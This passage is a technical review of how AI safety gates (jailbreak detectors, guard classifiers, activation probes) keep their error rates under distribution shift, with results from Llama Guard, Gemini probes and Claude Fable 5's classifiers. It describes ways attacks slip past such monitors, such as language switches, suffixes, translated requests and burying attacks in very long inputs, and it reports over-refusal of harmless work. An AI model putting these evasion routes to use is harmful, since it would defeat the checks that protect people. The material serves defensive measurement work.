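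| Total variation distance | False positive rate at most | Largest density ratio | False positive rate at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 2 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 6% | 5 | 5% |
| 0.10 | 11% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 31% | 100 | 100% |

The distance is 0.05 if 5% of harmless traffic is of a kind that the control set lacks. If the gate flags all of that traffic, the false positive rate rises to 5.95%, almost exactly the limit. The density ratio doesn't help here, because it is infinite for items that the control set could never have contained.

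The density ratio is more useful when familiar groups change in size. If one group grows from 5% of traffic to 20%, the distance is 0.15, which bounds the false positive rate at 16%, while the largest density ratio is 4, which bounds it at 4%. The rate can reach 4% if every false positive comes from the group that grew.

These limits are worst cases, and depending on where the threshold sits, they may be far too high for false positives and about right for misses. When the harmless bell curve moved up by half a standard deviation, the false positive rate rose to 3.4%. The total variation distance is 0.197, so the limit was 20.7%. It is loose here because the old and new curves differ most around the middle, far from the threshold. When the harmful curve moved down from 3 to 2, the miss rate rose from 25% to 63%. The limit was also 63%, because the threshold was close to the point where the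 old and new curves cross.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a conformal guarantee that doesn't require the control items to share a distribution. If the items are independent, the error rate can exceed its target by at most about twice the average total variation distance between a control item and the new one. The factor of 2 comes from letting the control items' distributions differ, and if they all come from one distribution, the simpler argument above applies without it. Barber and colleagues also point out that the bound depends on the distance between scores, which can be much smaller than the distance between the raw data. For example, two collections of prompts with almost no text in common can still get similar scores.

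Their theorem allows the operator to give some control items less weight, provided the weights don't depend on the data. The operator can use this to discount old examples, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* likewise suggests giving more recent data higher weights. If nothing has changed, discounting doesn't break the guarantee. On Australian electricity data, the ordinary method's coverage stayed far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version's coverage stayed close to it. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) starts from the same theorem.

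However, strict targets leave little room for discounting older examples. If the newest example has a weight just under 1, a 1% target requires the weights to add up to at least 99. If the newest weight is 0.99 and each older example counts for 1% less than the next newer one, the total never reaches 99, so the gate could never flag anything, no matter how many examples the operator collected.

### Reweighting the control set

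If the operator knows how the traffic has changed, they can do better than a worst-case limit. Tibshirani and colleagues weight each control item by its density ratio w, so that the control set imitates the new traffic. The gate then computes

p = (w(x) + total weight of control items scoring at or above s) / (w(x) + total weight of all control items),

where x is the new item, and again flags the item if p ≤ α. If every weight is 1, this is the original rule.

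The guarantee is exact if the ratios are right and only the inputs have shifted (covariate shift). It doesn't cover a new definition of harm or a model update that changes the scores.

The true ratios are unknown, but the operator can estimate them from unlabelled traffic by training a second classifier to tell control items from live ones. If this classifier gives an item probability q of being live, the estimated ratio is q / (1 − q), up to a constant that cancels in the formula.

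Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with five input variables. They resampled the test data so that the inputs shifted in a known way. With a 90% coverage target, ordinary conformal prediction covered an average of 82.2% of the shifted data across 5,000 trials. Weighting by the true likelihood ratios raised coverage to 90.8%, and weighting by estimated ratios raised it to 91.0%.

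Coverage varied more from trial to trial with the weights than it did without a shift, because a few heavily weighted examples were doing most of the work. The usual rule of thumb for this is the **effective sample size**,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Suppose that 10 of 200 harmless control examples are in French, and that French grows from 5% of harmless traffic to 50%. Reweighting the examples to match the new traffic gives each French example a weight of 10 and each of the others about 0.53. The effective sample size is then 38, meaning the 200 weighted examples are about as informative as 38 drawn from the new traffic.

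A new French item also has a weight of 10, so its p can't be lower than 10/210, or 4.8%. With a 1% target, the gate can never flag a French item, however high it scores, so an attacker could evade it by writing in French. The guarantee about false positives still holds, because the gate flags nothing in the part of the traffic for which it has too few examples. If the operator calibrates on harmful examples instead, the gate has to flag anything of a kind that the control set barely covers.

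### Weights that collapse without warning

Estimating a density ratio is easy with five input variables but much harder with the hundreds or thousands of numbers that a safety classifier uses to represent each prompt.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried the method on Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, and two smaller classifiers based on the DeBERTa language model. Leong intended the reweighting to start whenever a drift monitor raised an alarm, but tested the monitor and the reweighting separately. Each test used 300 control items and 200 shifted ones, with a coverage target of 90%. Leong estimated the ratios with a logistic regression on the classifier's internal representation and clipped them to between 0.1 and 10 to keep them stable.

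The table shows how many percentage points of coverage each shift cost without weights, and how many the weights gave back.

| Classifier | Public jailbreaks: lost / regained | Paraphrased harmful prompts: lost / regained | Attack suffixes: lost / regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 8.5 / 16.0 | 51.5 / 39.0 | 32.5 / 2.0 |
| Text-Moderation | 9.0 / 2.0 | 51.5 / 0.5 | −2.0 / 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 35.0 / 2.0 | 71.5 / 1.5 | 26.0 / 10.0 |
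| ShieldGemma | 22.5 / 7.5 | 72.5 / 0.5 | 44.5 / 6.0 |

For every classifier except DeBERTa, the logistic regression separated control items from shifted ones perfectly. It gave every control item a ratio near zero, and clipping raised all of these ratios to 0.1. Because the weights were then equal, the gate reverted to ordinary conformal prediction without any error message. The equal weights also gave an effective sample size of 300 out of 300, which would have reassured an operator who had learned to worry about low values, even though here it was a sign that the weighting had failed.

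The clipping also hid a useful warning. The formula of Tibshirani and colleagues gives the new item its own weight. If every control item has a ratio near zero and the new item doesn't, p is close to 1 for every label and the gate can't rule out any label. That would be the right result, because the control set contains nothing like the new traffic. Leong fixed the new item's weight at 1, which together with the clipping produced a threshold that looked normal.

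Some of the separation was overfitting. Leong randomly split one set of unshifted prompts in half and trained the same kind of regression to tell the halves apart, using Text-Moderation's 768-dimensional representation. The regression was 94% accurate on its training examples, but its AUROC on held-out examples was 0.53, about chance. Any operator can run this check, and it needs no labels. Leong didn't run it on Llama Guard or ShieldGemma.

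Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions before estimating the ratios raised coverage on the public jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. At 64 dimensions ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and at 128 both models' weights did. Leong measured this recovery on only one shift, so 32 dimensions may not be the right choice for others.

Even these gains are hard to interpret, as Leong acknowledges. The control items were all harmless and the shifted items all harmful, so the labels changed as well as the inputs, and the theorem wouldn't apply even with perfect ratios. Coverage after the shift was a kind of recall, the share of harmful items that scored high enough for "harmful" to enter the prediction set, at a cutoff derived from harmless items alone. Leong also didn't measure the size of the prediction sets, and a classifier can reach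 full coverage by putting both labels in every set. Where the weights had collapsed, at least part of the regained coverage came from fixing the new item's weight at 1, which raised the effective target from about 90% to 93%.

The finding about collapsed weights is the most important result here, and it doesn't depend on any of this. The coverage figures are weak evidence that the repair works on safety classifiers.

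### Estimating fewer numbers

An operator who can't estimate a ratio for every possible prompt may be able to estimate how the proportions of a few groups have changed.

Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, assume that live traffic is a new mixture of groups that the control set already contains. A domain classifier estimates the probability λ that a new item belongs to each group. The threshold is then the lowest score q for which

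Σ λ_k × (control items in group k scoring at most q) / (n_k + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where n_k is the number of control items in group k. When the domain classifier is certain about the group, this is the same as calibrating on that group alone.

The first version of the guarantee requires a perfect domain classifier. Wang and colleagues then weaken this requirement. If the operator averages the group probabilities over a batch of traffic, the probabilities only need to be right on average in every mixture that might occur. This is much more plausible, and a domain classifier that tells French from English should come close to it.

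But the method can't make up for having too few examples from a group. In the French case, with 190 control examples in other languages, 10 in French and an even mixture of live traffic, the left-hand side can't exceed 95.2%, so no threshold meets a 1% target. The operator would need at least 67 French examples. The theorem doesn't cover traffic from a group that is absent from the control set. For operators who don't know the groups, Wang and colleagues offer a version that weights control items by their similarity to the new one. However, they found that similar items don't always come from the same group, and they had to discard the least similar control data.

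The simplest case is a changed base rate, which the conformal literature calls **label shift**. Barber and colleagues credit Podkopaev and Ramdas with showing in 2021 that reweighting handles this too, with one weight for each label. A gate calibrated on harmless or harmful items alone doesn't need the correction, because neither error rate depends on the base rate. If half of a pooled control set is harmful but the base rate in deployment is 1 in 1,000, each harmful example gets a weight of 0.002 and each harmless one a weight of about 2. The pooled guarantee is then valid, but misses barely count toward it, which is another reason to calibrate on each class separately.

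All these methods try to correct for a shift the operator has measured. Online conformal updating instead adjusts the threshold in response to observed errors, so it requires a supply of fresh labels.

### Slack can absorb a shift

Thresholds can still meet their error targets after a shift, even when the guarantee no longer applies. Bedi and colleagues set CARE's thresholds for omissions on one medical dataset and used them unchanged on another. They did this for all 20 ordered pairs of five datasets, which ranged from short radiology reports to hospital discharge records with hundreds of sentences. The share of omissions not shown stayed at or below the 15% target in 19 of the 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other.

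This is because the thresholds were much stricter than necessary. On their own datasets they left only 2% to 10% of omissions unshown, because Learn-then-Test builds in a margin for an unlucky control set. That margin absorbed most of the shift. Four of the 20 transfers were also easy because they were to the radiology reports, where every threshold left less than 1% of omissions unshown.

CARE's check for unsupported sentences had a smaller margin. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated it on the shorter discharge records and tested it on the longer ones, the failure rate was 17.5%, up from 12.7% with a random split. A document counts as a failure if the check misses even one unsupported sentence, so longer documents have more chances to fail. A gate meant to catch every harmful turn in a conversation would likely have the same problem as conversations get longer.

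An operator can leave a margin by setting the threshold stricter than the target requires. If the realised false positive rate is 0.2%, it will stay at or below 1% under any shift with a density ratio of up to 5. Under the bell curves, this means raising the threshold from 2.33 to 2.88, which lowers recall from 75% to 55%. CARE's margin also meant more reading for clinicians, who had to look at 62% to 72% of all source sentences on the three datasets with the longest documents. Bedi and colleagues still recommend recalibrating for each new setting. A target of 15% also leaves much more room for a margin than the 1% or less that a gate on live traffic usually needs.

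### A shift that leaves the inputs alone

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, used the same multiple-choice questions in the control set and the test set. They calibrated four open-weight language models with a coverage target of 90%. The models answered alone during calibration. In the test, each model first read a made-up conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer.

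Coverage fell from 90% to 74% because the models gave the correct answer a lower probability. The correct answer dropped out of the prediction set for 19.8% of the questions and entered it for 3.2%. When the fake peers disagreed with each other or were all correct, coverage rose above 90%. The effect also varied a lot by model. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B and still 90% for Gemma-2-9B.

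Weighting can't fix this. The questions haven't changed, so every density ratio is 1 and the weighted method is identical to the ordinary one. The operator could treat the conversation as part of the input, but then the ratio depends on which conversations the attacker writes, and the attacker can change them after seeing the operator's estimate.

Pressure also reduced coverage much more on some questions than on average. For the four models combined, overall coverage under pressure was 76%, but it fell from 87% to 47% among the tenth of questions whose correct answers had only just made it into the prediction set. An attacker doesn't need to know the right answers to find vulnerable questions. When Hu and Su applied pressure only to the 10% of questions on which the combined system was least confident, coverage of those questions fell from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell from 90%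 to 86%.

The study used multiple-choice questions from science exams and a test of common misconceptions, so it isn't direct evidence about safety gates. But a guard model that reads a whole conversation could have the same weakness, since other text in the conversation might change the score it gives to an identical request. Statistically, this is like the model updates that moved probe scores while the prompts stayed fixed, except that an attacker can cause this change at will.

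Recalibrating on questions with the fake peers present brought coverage back to 90% by enlarging the prediction sets from an average of 2.4 of the four options to 3.1. Under a policy of answering only when a single option remained and otherwise asking a human, the combined system answered 44.6% of questions by itself before the attack and 3.6% after recalibration.

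## False positives when harmless traffic differs from the control set

Total variation distances and density ratios bound the worst effect a shift could have. An operator can measure how a particular shift affects false positives, because harmless traffic is plentiful. They set the threshold on the control set, freeze the whole gate, run it on harmless items from the intended use, and count the flags.

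Even without any shift, the realised false positive rate will rarely equal the target, because of sampling error in both the control set and the new items. If an operator sets the threshold on 200 control prompts and tests it on 500 new ones, and all 700 are exchangeable, a gate with a 5% target has a 95% chance of flagging no more than about 9% of the new prompts. With a 1% target, the limit is about 3.4%, or 17 flags. For other sample sizes or targets, an operator can pool the scores, repeatedly split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and each time set the threshold on the first group and record the share flagged in the second. The limit is the 95th percentile of those shares.

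A measured false positive rate above the limit is good evidence of a shift, but a rate below it is only weak evidence against one. At the 1% target, if a shift doubled the false positive rate, the measured rate would still be under the limit about two times in three.

Attacks mislabeled as harmless can also inflate the measured false positive rate. If 1 in 100 of the supposedly harmless prompts is really an attack, and the gate flags it, a true rate of 1% will look like 2%. Someone should read the flagged prompts before counting them as false positives, which is not much work when there are only a few dozen.

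### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues ran this test on five jailbreak detectors. Four use a language model's internal signals. MTK compares a prompt with stored examples, GradSafe compares the gradients that prompts produce, HiddenDetect checks the model's hidden states for signs of refusal, and the fourth is a linear probe. The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, is a simple baseline that measures how improbable the prompt's text is.

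Each threshold was set to give a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages that real people sent to a chatbot. The table gives the actual false positive rates.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
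| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Nineteen of the 20 combinations had false positive rates above the 5% target, and 16 were above 9%, the most that sampling error could explain. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, 19 of 20 again exceeded the target. The thresholds worked on the kind of data they came from. When Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK with Llama-2 on new Dolly prompts, its false positive rate was close to 5%.

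An automatic process labeled the WildChat prompts harmless, so some of those counted as false positives could have been real attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues removed the prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak, and the false positive rates hardly changed.

They also considered whether 200 prompts were too few. Their ToxicChat control set had about 1,000, so comparing it directly with the Dolly set would confuse the effect of size with the effect of source. They therefore cut the ToxicChat set to 200 prompts and calibrated MTK on that. Its false positive rate on real traffic was still lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts was responsible. They did this for only one detector and don't give the size of the difference. For the other detectors, the 9% limit is enough to rule out sample size as the cause, because it already allows for a control set of 200.

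One reason for the gap is that MTK and the probe had other Dolly prompts among their reference or training examples. New Dolly prompts resembled those examples and got low scores, so the threshold was too low for prompts from other sources. This mistake is easy to make because no prompt appears in both sets, and an ordinary check for duplicates would miss it. It can't explain the whole gap, because GradSafe and windowed perplexity had no Dolly examples to learn from, and GradSafe on Mistral had the highest rate in the table.

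Thresholds set on ToxicChat or WildChat transferred to the other dataset better than thresholds set on Dolly transferred to either, though not perfectly. An operator with no traffic of their own yet may therefore get a better control set from a few hundred prompts by another group of real users than from a tidy collection of instructions like Dolly.

### The price of resetting the threshold

Resetting the threshold on real prompts corrected the false positive rate. For the linear probe on Llama-2, it fell from 19.8% to 4.0% on ToxicChat prompts not used in the calibration. But the share of jailbreaks the probe caught, averaged over twelve attack families, also fell, from 95.4% to 70.5%. The table shows this average share for two detectors on all four models.

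| Model | Linear probe, curated threshold | Linear probe, real-user threshold | GradSafe, curated threshold | GradSafe, real-user threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 95.4% | 70.5% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3 | 88.0% | 68.3% | 85.6% | 64.6% |
| Mistral | 76.5% | 50.6% | 75.4% | 35.0% |
| Vicuna | 76.5% | 40.3% | 74.4% | 41.0% |

Changing the threshold did not affect how well the probe can tell attacks from ordinary prompts. At the old threshold, it caught 95% of attacks but also flagged a fifth of real users' harmless prompts. At the new threshold, which gives roughly the false positive rate the operator asked for, it catches 70.5% of attacks. A detection rate measured at a threshold set on curated prompts is too optimistic for the same reason that the false positive rate is.

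Resetting the threshold reduced GradSafe's detection rate more on the model where its false positive rate had been higher. Detection fell by 8 percentage points on Llama-2, where the false positive rate had been only 7.8%, and by 40 points on Mistral, where it had been 30.4%. HiddenDetect's curated threshold on Mistral had been too strict, so resetting it raised detection from 3.7% to 9.4%, which is still very poor.

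The averages also hide some attack families that the gates barely detected. At the 5% target, 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate under 20%. In the most extreme case, MTK missed almost all the attacks with an added suffix on Llama-3. Excluding the suffix attacks only lowers the count from 11 pairings to 9, and in eight of those nine, the gate missed most of the attacks in a family that uses requests translated into another language.

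The family of requests a gate misses depends on the underlying model. MTK caught 3.4% of the translated requests on Llama-2 and 75.2% on Llama-3. It caught 10.8% of a family of machine-refined templates on Mistral, compared with more than 93% on both Llama models. An operator who switches models can't assume that the old results still hold, even with the same detector and a newly set threshold.

A 1% target is harder still. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC of any combination, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks at this target. The best internal detector, the linear probe on Llama-3, caught 41.6%. Windowed perplexity did badly on most attack families but caught every suffix attack on three of the four models, presumably because the suffixes are such odd text. Running it alongside an internal detector would catch the suffix attacks that the internal detector misses, but would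 add a second set of false positives.

Tehabsim and colleagues also tried to close the gap by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference examples with prompts built like the suffix attacks, resetting the threshold to 5% each time. Detection of the suffix family rose from 0.2% to 100% on Llama-3 and from 1.1% to 100% on Vicuna, while the average for the other eleven families fell by about six points on Llama-3 and seven on Vicuna. On Mistral, detection of the suffix family fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Swapping in ordinary malicious prompts instead had almost no effect on Llama-3 or Vicuna, so the changes on those two models depended on the kind of example swapped in.

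Detection also depends heavily on which reference examples happen to be drawn. With the same test prompts and only the reference examples redrawn, MTK's detection rate for the suffix family on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%.

These figures cover attack prompts, many of which do no harm. When Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, only 3 met a stricter test of whether anyone could act on them. On the other hand, all the attacks were public, and nobody had adapted them to the detectors. Adapted attacks would probably lower the detection rates further.

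### The right kinds of traffic in the wrong proportions

A control set can also cover too narrow a range of tasks. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a gate against malicious instructions that spread from one email agent to the next. Its score measures how much text a reply shares with the emails the agent retrieved. This makes some sense because an agent that passes on an instruction often copies it, but a harmless reply can also score high when a user asks for a quotation from those emails.

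Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies from each of two language models, Luna and Sol, split equally among plain acknowledgements, quotations, paraphrases and reused templates. Xiao set the gate's threshold just above the fourth-highest score, which allowed at most three false positives. Neither model had any, so the top four scores must have been tied. Xiao then tested 192 new replies per model on the same four tasks, but with different request wording and email formatting. The gate flagged 15 of Luna's (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%).

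None of the 192 replies were flagged, but they came from only 24 request templates, so they may be worth little more than 24 independent examples. In that case, the 95% upper bound on the true flag rate would be 11.7%, compared with about 1.6% if all 192 replies were independent. Sampling error might therefore explain Luna's 7.8%, but it can't plausibly explain Sol's 35.9%.

The request wording and the email format changed together, so Xiao can't tell which caused the false alarms. In an earlier run, the test replies used the same templates as the control set, and the calibrated gate raised no false alarms. The stricter threshold also detected few attacks, catching 1 of the 19 Luna replies that actually passed an instruction on to two later agents, compared with 11 at the default threshold.

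At the default threshold, the gate flagged 51% of Sol's legitimate replies: all 96 quotations and reused templates, 2 of the 48 paraphrases and none of the 48 acknowledgements. The 51% therefore mostly reflects how many quotations and templates Xiao included. In an office where 2% of replies quote or reuse text and the rest are acknowledgements, the same gate would have a false positive rate of about 2%. A pooled rate applies only to the mixture it came from, but an operator who reports the rate for each task can calculate the total for any mixture.

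### Passing in one direction

The result of a transfer test can depend on which dataset is used as the control set. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied probes for requests that come with a picture. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the picture shows fresh food but harmful if the food is spoiled.

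One study trained probes at four depths in each of two vision-language models and set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate. It then moved each probe and its threshold between two benchmarks, VSCBench and MSSBench. From VSCBench to MSSBench, the false positive rate was between 1.7% and 13.6%, so some of the eight configurations met the target. From MSSBench to VSCBench, it was between 55.0% and 79.5%, so every configuration flagged most of the harmless inputs there.

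When the control and test data came from the same benchmark but shared no photographs, the realised false positive rates were between 2.2% and 6.7%. That range is about what sampling error would produce with control sets of roughly 300 harmless examples, so the method of setting the threshold worked until the data changed.

Resetting the threshold on the new benchmark brought the false positive rate of all 16 configurations to between 4.2% and 5.1%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this was inevitable, because they measured the rate on the same examples they had used to reset the threshold. The reset probes were still of little use. Their AUROCs on the new benchmark were between 0.48 and 0.67, and on average they caught 6% to 14% of the hazards, while flagging 5% of items at random would catch 5%. Even with the best threshold that could be chosen using the test labels, average recall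 never rose above 15%. Probes trained on the new benchmark caught 30% to 41% of hazards in photographs held out from training.

This also applies to the configurations that met the target. A probe that can no longer rank hazards can still flag 5% or 2% of harmless items, so it would pass a test that used only harmless data.

### Low precision with few false positives

Low precision in deployment is easy to confuse with a high false positive rate. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a self-harm detector built at IBM. Zhang and Ren trained it on posts from two Reddit forums, one about suicide and one for teenagers, and it did very well on held-out posts. They then ran it on prompts and answers from chatbot logs and concluded that false refusals made detectors of this kind almost unusable.

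| Test data | False positive rate | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out Reddit posts | 1.77% | 4.0% | 98% |
| Chatbot logs | 0.37% | 64.0% | 30% |

The false positive rate fell. It was also lower, at 0.62% to 1.15%, on the three parts of a second benchmark built from material that users submitted to an AI platform. Precision on those parts was between 0% and 13%.

Precision fell because self-harm was much rarer in the logs. About half of the Reddit posts were positive examples, but the percentages reported for the logs imply that only 89 of the 20,000 items were. They also imply that the detector caught 32 of those and raised 74 false alarms, for a precision of about 30%. That is better than the Reddit results predicted. With the same error rates as on Reddit, the detector would have caught about 85 and raised about 350 false alarms, for a precision of just under 20%.

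The false positive rate on unfiltered traffic was probably higher than these low rates. Zhang and Ren kept only the items on which all five human annotators agreed. This made the labels reliable but removed the ambiguous messages, where a detector would make most of its false positives.

A team that saw that 70% of its flags were wrong might well raise the threshold, which would increase the misses, already the much worse problem. Zhang and Ren traced some of the misses to the style of the text. When they had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts and ran the detector again, the miss rate rose from 4% to 30%, while the false positive rate rose only from 1.77% to 1.87%.

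To fix this, they retrained with false alarms from the logs added to the training data as a third class. On the logs, precision rose to 82%, the false positive rate fell to 0.09% and the miss rate fell to 6.7%. The gain would likely be smaller on another company's traffic, because the new training examples came from the same logs as the test.

### The classifiers on Claude Fable 5

There is much less public evidence from large deployed gates, but Claude Fable 5 is unusually well documented. It launched on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Flagged requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and warned that they would sometimes flag harmless requests.

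The 5% figure is the share of sessions with at least one flag, including correct flags, so it is not a false positive rate. If a session had 20 requests, each equally likely to trigger the gate independently of the others, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. SecurityBrief quotes a practitioner who mistook the figure for a false positive rate of roughly 5% and saw far more flags than that on legitimate security prompts. That experience is consistent with the 5% figure because most sessions have nothing to do with security.

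Outside testers found the same unevenness. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the company's tasks, while the organisers of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35%. Vals AI, another evaluator, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the model's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

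The complaints came from people whose work fell within the affected traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had estimated its separate, hidden safeguard on AI research would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that the backlash began within hours. Much of the anger was about the secrecy, but 0.03% of all traffic can also include a large share of one profession's requests. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic and praised the model, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

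Distribution shift may account for very few of these false positives. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic likewise intended most biology questions to be flagged. An outsider would need to know Anthropic's target false positive rate to separate the intended false positives from the unintended ones, and the launch announcement doesn't give it.

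The false positive rate also depends on what counts as harmless. In a later post about its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic lists debugging, patching and reverse engineering malware as benign, so blocking them is probably a mistake. It classes searching for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find as "low-risk dual use", a category where it expects to allow many requests but still blocks a large share as a precaution. A security engineer would count blocks in either category as false positives.

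The false positive rate has both risen and fallen since launch. In late June, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Tehabsim and colleagues' suffix experiment showed a similar trade-off, but there the detection of other attacks got worse. The August update to the biology classifier reduced false positives. When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic wrote that the model's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

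Anthropic's own traffic is now a much better source of control examples than any public dataset. Since the launch, the company has kept all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. Because of this policy, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5, since its private questions would have been stored on Anthropic's servers.

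## Misses when harmful cases differ from the control set

An operator can test for misses in the same way as for false positives, by freezing the threshold and running the gate on harmful items that differ from the control set. But a single recall figure for all of those items can be misleading. If a gate catches every item of nine kinds and none of a tenth, its recall on a test set with equal numbers of each kind is 90%, yet anyone who sends the tenth kind gets through every time. Attackers look for such gaps and reuse them, so the proportions in a test set are a poor guide to the proportions in later attacks.

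The operator should therefore measure recall separately for each kind of harm, input length, form of conversation and version of the underlying model. Four kinds of harm, three lengths and two forms of conversation make 24 combinations, and the operator would need at least 1,416 harmful examples to promise 95% recall on each, even if it reuses the same examples for every model version.

It takes far fewer examples to find a kind of harmful case that the gate misses completely. If the true recall is 90%, the chance of missing five or more out of ten examples is about 1 in 600. Ten examples per combination are too few to guarantee much about recall, but they would reveal a large drop in it.

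### Short attacks and long ones

In Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The control set contained short attacks and ordinary short prompts unrelated to coding.

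The test sets were deliberately different. The harmful ones included:

- short attacks that security experts had selected and labelled
- attacks buried in very long inputs
- conversations that start out innocent and become malicious
- known attacks put through public jailbreak methods
- attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story

The harmless ones included short coding prompts, very long coding prompts, and "hard negatives" such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made them by adding whole code repositories before or after a short request.

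The training set had no long inputs because the activations for so many tokens don't fit in the memory of the training chips. The control set had none because the researchers wanted to set the threshold on different data from the test. An operator who had collected only short examples would be in the same position if users began pasting in entire codebases.

Kramár and colleagues set each threshold by minimizing a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. The control set had no hard negatives, so the quantity to minimize was

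(5 × miss rate + 50 × false positive rate) / 55.

An increase of one percentage point in the false positive rate therefore counts as much as an increase of ten points in the miss rate. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, this would mean treating one miss as about as bad as 100 false positives.

They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on the control set. The table gives results for some of the designs and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

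| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
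| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

All eight detectors look similar on short attacks, but their miss rates on long attacks range from 0% to 99%. The two that missed the most long attacks also flagged almost no harmless long prompts, so users would have had almost no false alarms to complain about. The MultiMax probe's perfect recall on long attacks means little because it also flagged most harmless long prompts.

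The percentages imply 231 long attacks. That is plenty to tell 3% from 88%, but the rolling-window probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash differ by only seven attacks.

### How length changes a score

These probes compute a result for every token, then combine the results into one score for the whole prompt. The combining method, called pooling, explains most of the failures.

Mean pooling averages the token scores. Suppose each token of an attack scores +5 and each token of ordinary code scores −2. The attack alone would average +5. If the attack is 200 tokens long and sits in 900,000 tokens of code, the average is −1.998, almost the same as the −2 for code alone. No threshold could reliably separate code that contains the attack from code that doesn't, because ordinary variation between codebases would be much larger than this difference.

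An **attention probe** averages across tokens using learned weights. This helps, but the weights have to add up to 1, so enough unimportant tokens can still outweigh a few important ones. If the probe gives each attack token about 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, 200 attack tokens would get 97% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 3% in a prompt of 900,000. Kramár and colleagues at one point describe the attention probe's trouble with long inputs as overtriggering, but in their results it flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks, which is what dilution would produce.

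**Max pooling** avoids dilution by using only the highest token score. The MultiMax probe does this for each of several "heads" (sets of learned weights) and adds the results. But the highest score tends to rise with the number of tokens, so a threshold set on short prompts is too low for long ones. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of triggering the gate, while one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

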